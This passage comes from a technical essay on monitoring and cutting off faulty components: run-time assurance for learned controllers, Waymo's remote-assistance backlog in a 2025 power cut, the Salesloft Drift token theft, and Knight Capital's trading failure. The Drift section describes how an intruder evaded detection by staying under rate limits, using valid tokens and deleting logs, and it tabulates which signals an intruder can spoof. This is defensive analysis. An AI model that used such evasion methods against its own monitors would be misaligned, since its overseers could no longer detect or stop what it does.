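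Waiting periods must never delay a switch to the proven backup. He and Schumann's rule against frequent switching applies to fallbacks as well as networks, so engineers would have to exempt emergencies from it. The gradual handover that He and Schumann use to avoid jolts also delays the backup's full control. If the faulty network steers right and the backup steers left, an equal mixture of their commands keeps the aircraft going straight. The delay in the threshold formula therefore has to include the time until the backup has full control.

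Some designs avoid the abrupt switch. A control barrier function leaves the unproven controller active and changes each of its commands only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this method to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

### Diagnosing a failed thruster

Run-time assurance works without diagnosing the fault. If the aircraft is too far from the centerline, the monitor applies the brakes, whether the cause is dirt, fog or an error in the neural network. This makes the method robust, but braking ends the trip. A system that could identify the faulty part might be able to continue without it.

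In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) tested this at Vanderbilt University on a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters. Here the faulty part is a thruster, and the neural network diagnoses the fault. Once a second, the network compares the commands sent to the thrusters with their actual speeds and estimates which thruster has lost power and how much.

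If one of the four thrusters that move the vehicle horizontally still delivers 63% of its normal thrust, the system reduces its partner to 65%, and the vehicle runs straight again. If one delivers less than half, the system switches both off, and the vehicle continues more slowly. If one of the two vertical thrusters is faulty, the system raises an alarm, and if the fault persists, the vehicle surfaces. The system does not rebalance the vertical thrusters, because the vehicle might then lack the power to surface.

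A second program decides whether to trust each diagnosis. It measures how far the new reading lies from typical examples of the diagnosed fault, relative to the nearest other fault. It then calculates the share of known examples that fit their own category no better than this one does. If only 2% do, the reading is strange, and the diagnosis gets a credibility of 0.02. The program also calculates a confidence, which is 1 minus the best score of any other diagnosis. A reading unlike anything in the training data scores badly for every diagnosis, so its credibility is low but its confidence is high. That explains why the best formula the researchers found gives confidence a negative weight:

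0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence.

The program accepts the diagnosis if the result is above −0.1. Otherwise, the system leaves the thrusters as they are.

The study used more than 400 simulated runs. The researchers used 349 to collect training and calibration data. They then ran 60 new missions with a damaged thruster, with and without the diagnosis and rebalancing.

| | Without diagnosis | With diagnosis |
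|---|---|---|
| Missions not completed | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average distance from the planned path | 5.75 m | 1.63 m |

The system reacted 2.42 seconds after the fault on average. It was slowest with mild damage, where the average reached 8.37 seconds for one kind of fault, but mild damage also does the least harm. The six remaining failures all came from severe faults in one of the two rear thrusters. A correct diagnosis could not save these missions because the vehicle could not complete them with what still worked.

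Stojcsics and colleagues write that "recall" rose from 84.05% for the network alone to 98.37% with the second program. The network's diagnoses were correct 84.05% of the time, but the published figures are consistent only if 98.37% is the share of those correct diagnoses that the second program accepted. On that reading, it also rejected about 70% of the wrong ones, and 94.5% of the diagnoses the system acted on were correct. That is a clear improvement over 84%, but a smaller one than the paper's comparison suggests. The network's own probability estimates were a much worse guide to which diagnoses to accept. Accepting only those with an estimated probability of at least 99% would have rejected 81% of all diagnoses, and most of the rejected ones were correct.

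Even 94.5% is far from a guarantee in the sense of F3269, because a wrong diagnosis could make the system weaken a healthy thruster. The two methods work best together because diagnosis keeps more missions going, while a simple proven backup, such as surfacing, limits the harm when the diagnosis is wrong. The results also come from a simulator in which only one thruster failed at a time and the missions resembled those used for training.

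### Flight tests and regulators in 2025 and 2026

Tests have since moved from simulators to real aircraft, with pilots as the trusted backup. In May 2025, Boeing tested machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the tests were part of a joint project with EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, to work out what EASA should require of such systems. Boeing (2025) explains that pilots would constantly watch the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot in flight.

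In March 2026, NASA and Boeing tested aircraft that followed digital taxi routes autonomously while sensors scanned for obstacles. During a landing approach, the sensors detected a vehicle on the runway. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a flight in which software from Merlin Labs flew a Caravan and answered a mock air traffic controller by radio. A test pilot sat at the controls and authorized a change of course.

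A pilot is a capable backup but is hard to fit into the threshold formula. If the pilot of the taxiing aircraft needs three seconds to notice a problem and react, instead of the automatic system's half second, the threshold falls from 6.25 to 2.5 m. The successful tests also provide little evidence of how well a monitor would contain a fault. To measure this, engineers would have to plant faults, as Collins did, and record how far the aircraft strays and how often it stops unnecessarily.

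Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, limits the problem by using less machine learning. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Joby representative says the company's autonomous system relies on machine learning only for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. Each of these functions still needs a monitor or other evidence of safety, but the rest of the system can go through ordinary certification.

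Regulators have not settled how much a monitor can replace proof about the network. F3269 offers run-time assurance as an alternative or supplement to conventional certification. EASA's 2021 guidelines, as He and Schumann summarize them, call for extensive evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished network. Developers must decide whether this evidence is sufficient and, if it is not, add other measures to reduce the risk, such as a monitor and a backup controller. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* reports that EASA later extended its guidance to more autonomous systems and used Boeing's taxiing project as an example.

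In 2026, EASA and its American counterpart, the FAA, were still developing their guidance on AI. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both emphasize validating the model, making it transparent, and monitoring it continuously. A manufacturer therefore cannot yet assume that a proven monitor and backup will be enough for certification, even if they would keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the network did.

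## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut

Merlin Labs' test pilot had only one aircraft to watch, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shares a small pool of remote staff among all its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. So many cars sent the staff confirmation requests at once that some stood in the road waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service.

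### From a dark traffic light to a person

A Waymo car deals with a dark traffic light in three steps.

1. **Perception.** The car's sensors and software find a traffic light and detect that no lamp is lit.
2. **Planning.** The car treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns.
3. **Confirmation.** In some cases, the car first asks the remote staff whether it is safe to proceed. Someone trained for that type of request looks at the scene and answers.

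The staff do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the car resolves most questions itself before anyone replies. But a car that asks for help at a dark traffic light waits for the answer. The average probably does not show this difference, because it also includes simple requests, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

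The car's uncertainty works like a monitor, and the staff member is the fallback for the car's judgment. If no answer comes, the car fails closed by standing still. Waymo's lawyer told the state regulator, in the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), that the company had designed the cars early on with a bias towards asking. That threshold was reasonable at the time, since an unnecessary question usually took a few seconds. But a false alarm is more disruptive when many other cars are also asking, and the threshold did not account for this.

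### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

In a later filing, Waymo (2026) describes several quiet hours followed by a surge in requests. Accounts from outside the company include city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and the mayor's messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

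| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
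| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking firefighters, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of stranded cars than at any other time that day |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some for ordinary reasons such as traffic. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary is the number of stops, not cars.

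Most crossings evidently went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of them, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. But a few cars can still do a lot of harm if they stop in front of ambulances and buses, and one city bus waited 41 minutes.

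Waymo's description of the first hours as quiet is open to doubt. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately (The Voice of San Francisco), and dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m. Both accounts could be partly right, because a few blocked streets can cause serious trouble before the queue of requests becomes long. The surge at 5 p.m. coincided with sunset. An unlit traffic light is harder to recognize in the dark, which may have led more cars to request help, though Waymo does not give this as a reason.

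The mobile network may also have contributed. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by LightSource, said the power cut had affected local connectivity and delayed some confirmations. Waymo's filing to the regulator mentions only the volume of requests. The cause matters because extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

### Why the queue grew

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 staff can each handle one request a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, the staff clear them promptly, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 20 minutes.

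The backlog also persists after the surge in requests ends. If requests fall back to 20 a minute, the staff can clear only ten more each minute than arrive, so the backlog takes an hour to disappear. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service.

Request numbers on normal days don't predict such a surge. Waymo sets its staffing from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage. If requests arrive independently at an average of 20 a minute, more than 30 arrive in only about one minute in 74, and the staff soon catch up. The chance of 60 in one minute is less than one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply in a power cut, because hundreds of cars then send the same request for the same reason.

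The simple example overstates how long the backlog keeps growing. A backlog of 600 means that 600 cars are stopped, and a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose instead that 300 cars are in the area and each sends one request per five minutes of driving. At first they send 60 requests a minute, but the rate falls as cars stop. The backlog stops growing when 150 cars are driving and 150 are waiting, because 150 moving cars send 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Each waiting car then gets an answer after five minutes.

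Waymo has not published the real rates. If its 70 staff took 20 seconds per request and did nothing else, they could answer 210 requests a minute. With 600 cars in the area, demand would exceed that if each car sent a request about every three minutes. That rate is plausible in a district where every traffic light is dark.

The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff may have had to free certain cars first. If five cars are stopped in a line, the last one can't move until the cars ahead of it do, even if staff have already answered it.

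Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its ride service completed every trip that day. Its cars use driver assistance with a person at the wheel, so each car has its own human fallback and does not have to wait for one. Waymo's design is meant to avoid the cost of putting a driver in every car.

### Handing over to overloaded people

When a Waymo car blocks an emergency, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to Waymo's staff through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the staff cannot move the car remotely, they can release the controls to the firefighters. Everything after the hand signals depends on reaching someone at Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed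 answers on the hotline. The emergency control therefore failed for much the same reason as the component it was supposed to override. Cloudflare's dashboard failed in the same way in November 2025.

The hotline had already shown this weakness on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

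*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, focuses on the shorter delays in sending signals. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical delays are 150 milliseconds from its US centers and 250 from the Philippines, and its staff advise the cars instead of driving them. The 20-minute queue in the invented example is 4,800 times as long as the delay from the Philippines, so staffing matters far more than distance for a car waiting at an intersection.

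A quick answer can also be wrong. The Markey report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a long queue might raise it, since staff who almost always answer "go ahead" have good reason to look less carefully when hundreds of cars are waiting. Outsiders cannot check this because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

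### Could Waymo have closed only one district?

Waymo says it paused the service because the power cut continued and officials wanted the streets clear for emergency crews. It directed its cars to park where they could and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo was technically able to set a narrower limit, since it excluded the areas that still had no power when it resumed service the next day. On the first afternoon, it could presumably have sent no new trips into the third of the city without power and let the cars already there finish theirs. Fewer cars would then have been in the area when requests surged at 5 p.m.

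By 5:55 p.m., closing one district would have helped less. The stranded cars already needed responses from remote staff, and traffic jams could spread beyond the dark streets. Remote staff also work as a general pool, so a backlog from one district can delay cars elsewhere. Suspending the whole service was sensible by then, but it came almost an hour after the surge began. It also could not remove the cars from the street, and a stopped robotaxi, unlike an unused refund tool, can still block a fire engine.

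An even narrower option was to switch off only the confirmation step for dark intersections. The check would then have failed open, with cars crossing without confirmation from staff. The danger depends on how often staff prevent a crash. If they prevent one at every 100,000 dark intersections, skipping the check at 7,000 would cause 0.07 crashes on average, a risk worth taking to keep ambulances moving. If they prevent one at every 1,000, it would cause seven. Waymo's decision to reduce these requests suggests that it thinks staff rarely prevent crashes, but it has not published a rate.

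### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests to remote staff. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that cars in such a region need not contact the remote staff about dark traffic lights. In the invented example, reducing requests from 60 to 20 a minute would restore normal service with the same 30 staff. To handle all 60 requests equally well, the company would need 90 staff, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

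A second change is an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights. If it had gone off at 5 p.m., it could have given Waymo up to 55 more minutes to act. An alert helps only if someone responds to it, and Knight Capital ignored its warning emails in 2012. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

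Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). His description fits the late suspension and the unanswered hotline, but it fits the queue less well because engineers had written the rule that made cars send requests to remote staff and wait. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help most with problems that engineers have not anticipated in a software update.

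San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo first called the number of stops confidential, then released it three weeks later. It still has not told the city how long each stop lasted. Staff at the state's utilities commission later asked Waymo for its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

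California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). When officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it (Transport Topics). These deadlines apply to answering the call and sending the instruction, but a car stuck in traffic may still be slow to leave. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather its cars operate in (CDLLife), without imposing a full suspension.

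### Later tests

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, fireworks traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Again, one outside event affected many cars at once, but the cause was congestion, which a blackout marker does not address. GSMinfo, summarizing an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the city now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. It also cites Cummings's estimate that each Waymo delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

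In November 2026, the DMV imposed a narrower limit, barring Waymo from California's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo could still drive on city streets. It also stopped using freeways in other states.

A storm flooded San Francisco a day after that order. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance, but cars still blocked flooded streets, and the company suspended service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. (CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026)). At least five cars got stuck. One passenger said staff tried for half an hour before they got the car into the right-hand lane (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)).

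Before the next storm, Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early keeps cars out of floodwater and avoids a surge in requests for help, but it also cancels rides that might have gone well. Waymo can pause early for a storm because forecasters can predict one days ahead, but a substation fire happens without such warning. Neither the fireworks nor the floods showed whether Waymo's cars can now cross a large blacked-out district without requesting help.

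## Cutting off the compromised Drift chat agent

In August 2025, an intruder misused Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft that talked to visitors on business websites. This was a deliberate attack, unlike the accidental failures at Cloudflare, Anthropic and Waymo. Drift was a component of other companies' systems and had standing permission to read their records in Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support data. The intruder stole these permissions from Drift's servers and used them to copy the records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potential victims.

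### How the permissions worked

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it has permission. Tokens let applications exchange data without asking users to log in again, as ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) explains. Anyone who copies a token can use it unless the service makes further checks. The intruder stole access tokens and also refresh tokens, which programs often receive under OAuth, the usual standard, and can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

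Cloudflare was one of the victims. Its chain of permissions had four links:

1. Cloudflare put Drift on its website so that visitors could contact the company.
2. It connected Drift to its Salesforce account, which also contained its customers' support cases.
3. Salesforce issued tokens for this connection, and Drift stored them on its own servers.
4. Salesforce answered requests that arrived with a valid token.

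The weak point was the third link, because Drift's servers held tokens for hundreds of companies. None of the published investigations describes anyone tricking the chatbot or its language model.

### August and September 2025

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft. Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) cover most of the response.

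| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account, and later takes tokens from Drift's servers |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies Salesforce records |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables Drift's connection altogether |
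| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft, revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables the link between Drift and Workspace |
| 28 August, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disables all other Salesloft apps too |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other apps, but not Drift |
| 16 September | Drift returns to customers' websites |

Salesloft's first diagnosis was too narrow. On 20 August, it told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. By then, the intruder had used tokens for Drift Email, which apparently stayed valid for another eight days. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce records untouched, but the intruder may have had access to one of Elastic's email accounts.

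Salesloft also asked administrators on 20 August to reconnect Drift by logging in to Salesforce again. This gave Drift a new token before anyone had established how the intruder got the old one. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who reconnected may have stored the new token on servers the intruder could still reach. Nobody has reported a second theft of this kind, and Salesforce removed the risk to its own records when it disabled the connection on 28 August.

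### What the cut-off achieved

Turning off the chatbot would not have stopped the theft. The intruder sent the stolen tokens to Salesforce from other computers, so the requests never passed through Drift. Once a token is revoked, the service that issued it rejects it no matter who sends it. Salesloft could get OAuth tokens revoked centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are simpler, long-lasting credentials, and they had to revoke those keys themselves in each service.

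Revocation blocked any further use of the stolen Salesforce tokens, but it came two days after the last theft that Larsen and colleagues recorded. Sam Curry, head of security at the security company Zscaler, revoked the company's Drift token after a warning from Salesforce, "even though it didn't really matter by that point," he told CyberScoop in *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. The warning came a week after the theft had ended, when, by Salesloft's account, the token should already have stopped working.

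The customer databases kept running throughout. Companies that used Drift lost their chatbot for 11 days, a modest price for time to repair it.

Salesforce's second step on 28 August disrupted more work. It cut off Salesloft's main sales platform, a separate product, for just under ten days. The platform's AI agents kept working with the last data they had received from Salesforce. Users could still send emails and make calls, but forecasting was unavailable and new activity did not reach Salesforce. Salesloft's staff later had to help customers reconcile the two sets of records. *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft's log of the disruption, shows that the company was investigating "disconnects and sync errors" 43 minutes after Salesforce had announced the cut-off. Whoever shuts off a component should tell its operators first, because they may otherwise waste time treating a deliberate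 shutdown as a fault.

Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the sales platform, so this wider cut-off was a false alarm in hindsight. But the intruder had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account for months, and on 28 August nobody could yet rule out that the platform's tokens had been stolen too. Ten days of stale data did far less harm than a second mass theft would have, so even a small chance of one justified the cut-off.

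Revoking access could not recover the data already copied, which included credentials for other systems. Customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support messages, and Larsen and colleagues believe these were the intruder's main target. Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it and found 104 tokens for its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse, but the intruder had held them for at least nine days.

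At other companies, some of the stolen credentials may have still worked months after Drift lost its access. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, a member of the group that claimed the Drift theft said the group had used secrets from that data to break into Gainsight, another app that connects to Salesforce. Cybersecurity Dive reports a similar claim about Telus Digital, a company that runs call centers. Criminals have reason to exaggerate, and although a sample of stolen data proves the theft from Telus, it doesn't show how the thieves got in.

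### Why hostile faults are harder to detect

Unlike an accidental fault, an intruder can adapt to the monitor. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder spent days exploring its Salesforce records and, on 14 August, looked up the limits on requests. Cloudflare believes the intruder wanted to stay below them to avoid detection. The usual calculations of false alarms and missed faults assume that the size of a fault does not depend on the threshold, which may not hold when an intruder can look up the threshold.

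The requests also carried valid tokens, so an error-rate monitor would have had little to detect. Separate resource pools would not have helped either, because they do not restrict which records a component reads.

Credentials let a hostile fault spread beyond the connections between components, which a crash usually follows. A password found in a support message, for example, can open a system that has no connection to the chat agent. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's records, the intruder tested a token that seemed to belong to a Cloudflare customer. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but it may have come from another victim of the Drift theft.

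A compromised component also cannot be trusted to report on itself. Drift presumably kept answering visitors normally during the theft, so it would have passed any test of its replies, including a circuit breaker's trial call. The intruder tried to remove the evidence by deleting the job that exported Cloudflare's support cases, 24 seconds after it finished on 17 August. Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. For this kind of fault, the monitor should watch the database that receives the requests and store its logs where nobody can delete them using the component's credentials.

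### Signals that could have exposed the theft

| Signal | What the intruder did | How an intruder can avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| Query volume | Counted whole categories of records, then exported all support cases | Copy the data slowly or stay below the limit |
| Client software | Sent requests labelled "python-requests" or "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" | Copy the label that Drift uses |
| Network address | Connected from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides users' locations | Send requests from Drift's own servers |

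At Cloudflare, a monitor of query volume might have detected the main export, but the export took only 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so a person who got the alert would probably have been too late to stop it. An alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address would have left plenty of time to revoke the token, because that login came 21 hours before the first large query and four and a half days before the export.

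A list of permitted addresses works better than a list of suspicious ones. Google published 20 addresses that the intruder had used, 18 of which belonged to Tor. In Cloudflare's records, the intruder used only the other two, which belonged to ordinary cloud companies, so blocking Tor would not have stopped the intruder there. One of those companies was Amazon, which also hosted Drift, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let some of the requests through.

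All of Drift's real traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, so customers could have Salesforce refuse requests from anywhere else. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that Okta, which sells login software and also used Drift, had set up Salesforce this way. When the intruder tried a stolen Drift token, Salesforce refused it, and Okta lost no data.

Okta's head of security, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up the restriction can take days or weeks of testing, and many services don't offer it. The list also has to be kept current, because a healthy component loses access if its supplier moves to new servers without updating the list.

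Bradbury argues that another safeguard, DPoP, would have prevented the theft. DPoP ties each token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, and that program has to sign its requests with the key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. But the intruder was inside Drift's servers, and if Drift had stored the keys next to the tokens, the intruder could have taken both.

### Limiting access before a breach

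Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a stolen credential even if no monitor detects the theft. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, yet the stolen credential could export the text of its support cases. A chat agent may need to look up a visitor or create a contact, but it probably doesn't need every old support message. In the online shop's assistant, the retriever's credential should give access only to the policy documents, and the refund tool's credential should allow it to refund the order in question but not to list other customers.

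Tokens that expire quickly also help, but only partly. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. The intruder had used the stolen credential for about 4.5 days before the main export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance (4.5 / 7) of cutting off access before the export. An intruder who expected the replacement could have skipped exploring and exported everything in a few minutes. Short-lived access tokens also achieve little if the intruder has the refresh token or can get the next access token from the supplier's servers.

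Companies also need a current list of what each component can reach. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but it left Drift's access token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The intruder used the token in the meantime. A safer test would have been to suspend the token in July and restore it only if something broke.

A list like this also speeds up the response. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends a standard that lets applications send security warnings directly to each other. Okta sells products that support such standards, but the three-day delay is a good reason to adopt one.

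### Proof of repair before reconnection

A few successful calls may be enough to show that a crashed component has recovered, but reconnecting a compromised one requires evidence about the cause and about every credential the intruder could have taken. Salesforce relied on Mandiant's check of Salesloft's repairs before reconnecting the sales platform. Mandiant had also verified that the platform was separate from Drift. Salesloft had hired Mandiant, so the check was not entirely independent, but it was much stronger than asking administrators to log in again.

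For Drift, Salesloft replaced credentials, improved its logging, reduced permissions and isolated the points where Drift connects to other services. Mandiant's summary reports that the intruder used personal access tokens in the GitHub account, and that Salesloft has since stopped allowing access with them. The summary does not explain how the intruder first got into the account, but such tokens no longer give access, even if nobody ever learns how the intruder obtained them.

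Drift's chat function came back two weeks before Mandiant finished its work on 30 September, and its connections to other services returned gradually. Restoring chat first makes sense because a chatbot without access to customer records can do much less harm. Salesforce closed its notice in June 2026 without announcing that Drift could reconnect. By then, Salesloft had decided to retire Drift and refer its customers to another company's AI agents, according to destinationCRM's *Clari + Salesloft Partners with 1mind* (2026). Salesloft presented the decision as a change of strategy and did not mention the breach.

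### Two breaches in 2026

A breach at the AI company Context.ai suggests that some companies still respond to intrusions by securing their servers without revoking all the tokens that may have been exposed. In March 2026, Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment and blocked the intruder's access. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some Context.ai users. According to Trend Micro, attackers used Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. Context.ai could have prevented the Vercel breach by revoking every token the intruder might have seen, provided that the attackers had not already used them.

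Detection was faster in June, when an intruder stole tokens from Klue, an app for tracking business competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* dates the theft to 11 June and Salesforce's warning to the next day. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known theft of records and the revocation. Salesforce may have improved its monitoring, or the Klue intruder may have been easier to notice. Klue says the warning concerned activity from Klue's integration service. If the requests came from Klue's servers, a list of permitted addresses would not have stopped them.

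The intruder got in through an old test credential that Klue had stopped using but never cancelled, an oversight like Zscaler's. Salesforce disabled Klue's connection on 17 June, but it could not revoke the tokens Klue held for other services. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists eight such services, including Slack and Google Drive.

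## Knight Capital's trading failure and the rules on shutting systems off

The US trading firm Knight Capital stopped using a software function in 2003 but, like Klue with its old test credential, never deleted it. On 1 August 2012, a mistake reactivated the function, and in about 45 minutes it made trades that cost Knight more than $460 million.

Knight used conventional trading software, not an AI system, but its failure is a useful case because regulators have written more specific shutdown rules for automated trading than for AI.

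### An old function on one of eight servers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The program at fault, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges.

The old function, Power Peg, also split orders. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

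In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to handle these orders and to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no mark on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

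When the market opened on 1 August, the same order could have two different outcomes.

1. An order arrived with the flag set to "yes".
2. On seven servers, the new code read the flag and handled the order correctly.
3. On the eighth, the old code read the same flag as an instruction to run Power Peg.
4. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customer's order was complete.

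In this way, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

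Installing code in stages normally limits the damage from a fault, but it probably didn't protect Knight, because the exchange's program had not started and the new kind of order could not yet arrive. Comparing the installed files on all eight servers would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

### Removing the new code from the healthy servers

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too.

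After this change, every flagged order went wrong, up from one in eight if orders were spread evenly across the servers.

The team understandably rolled back the new code, since it was the most recent change and reversing a recent change is often the quickest repair, as it was for several of Anthropic's faults. But a rollback restores a working system only if everything that interacts with the old code also returns to its earlier state. Knight restored the old program but not the old meaning of the flag. Running one flagged order on a restored server in a test environment would have revealed the problem.

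Two other actions would have been safer. Knight could have stopped accepting flagged orders, which would have prevented new cases on any server, although Power Peg would have continued with the orders it already had. Alternatively, Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges, which would have stopped all trading through SMARS before anyone had diagnosed the fault. Disconnecting only the eighth server would have been the most selective remedy, but the team needed to know which server was at fault. They could probably have identified it by counting trades per customer order on each server.

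### Four controls that did not stop the trading

Knight had several measurements that could have revealed the fault, but none was connected to a control that stopped SMARS.

| Control | What it measured | Why it did not stop SMARS |
|---|---|---|
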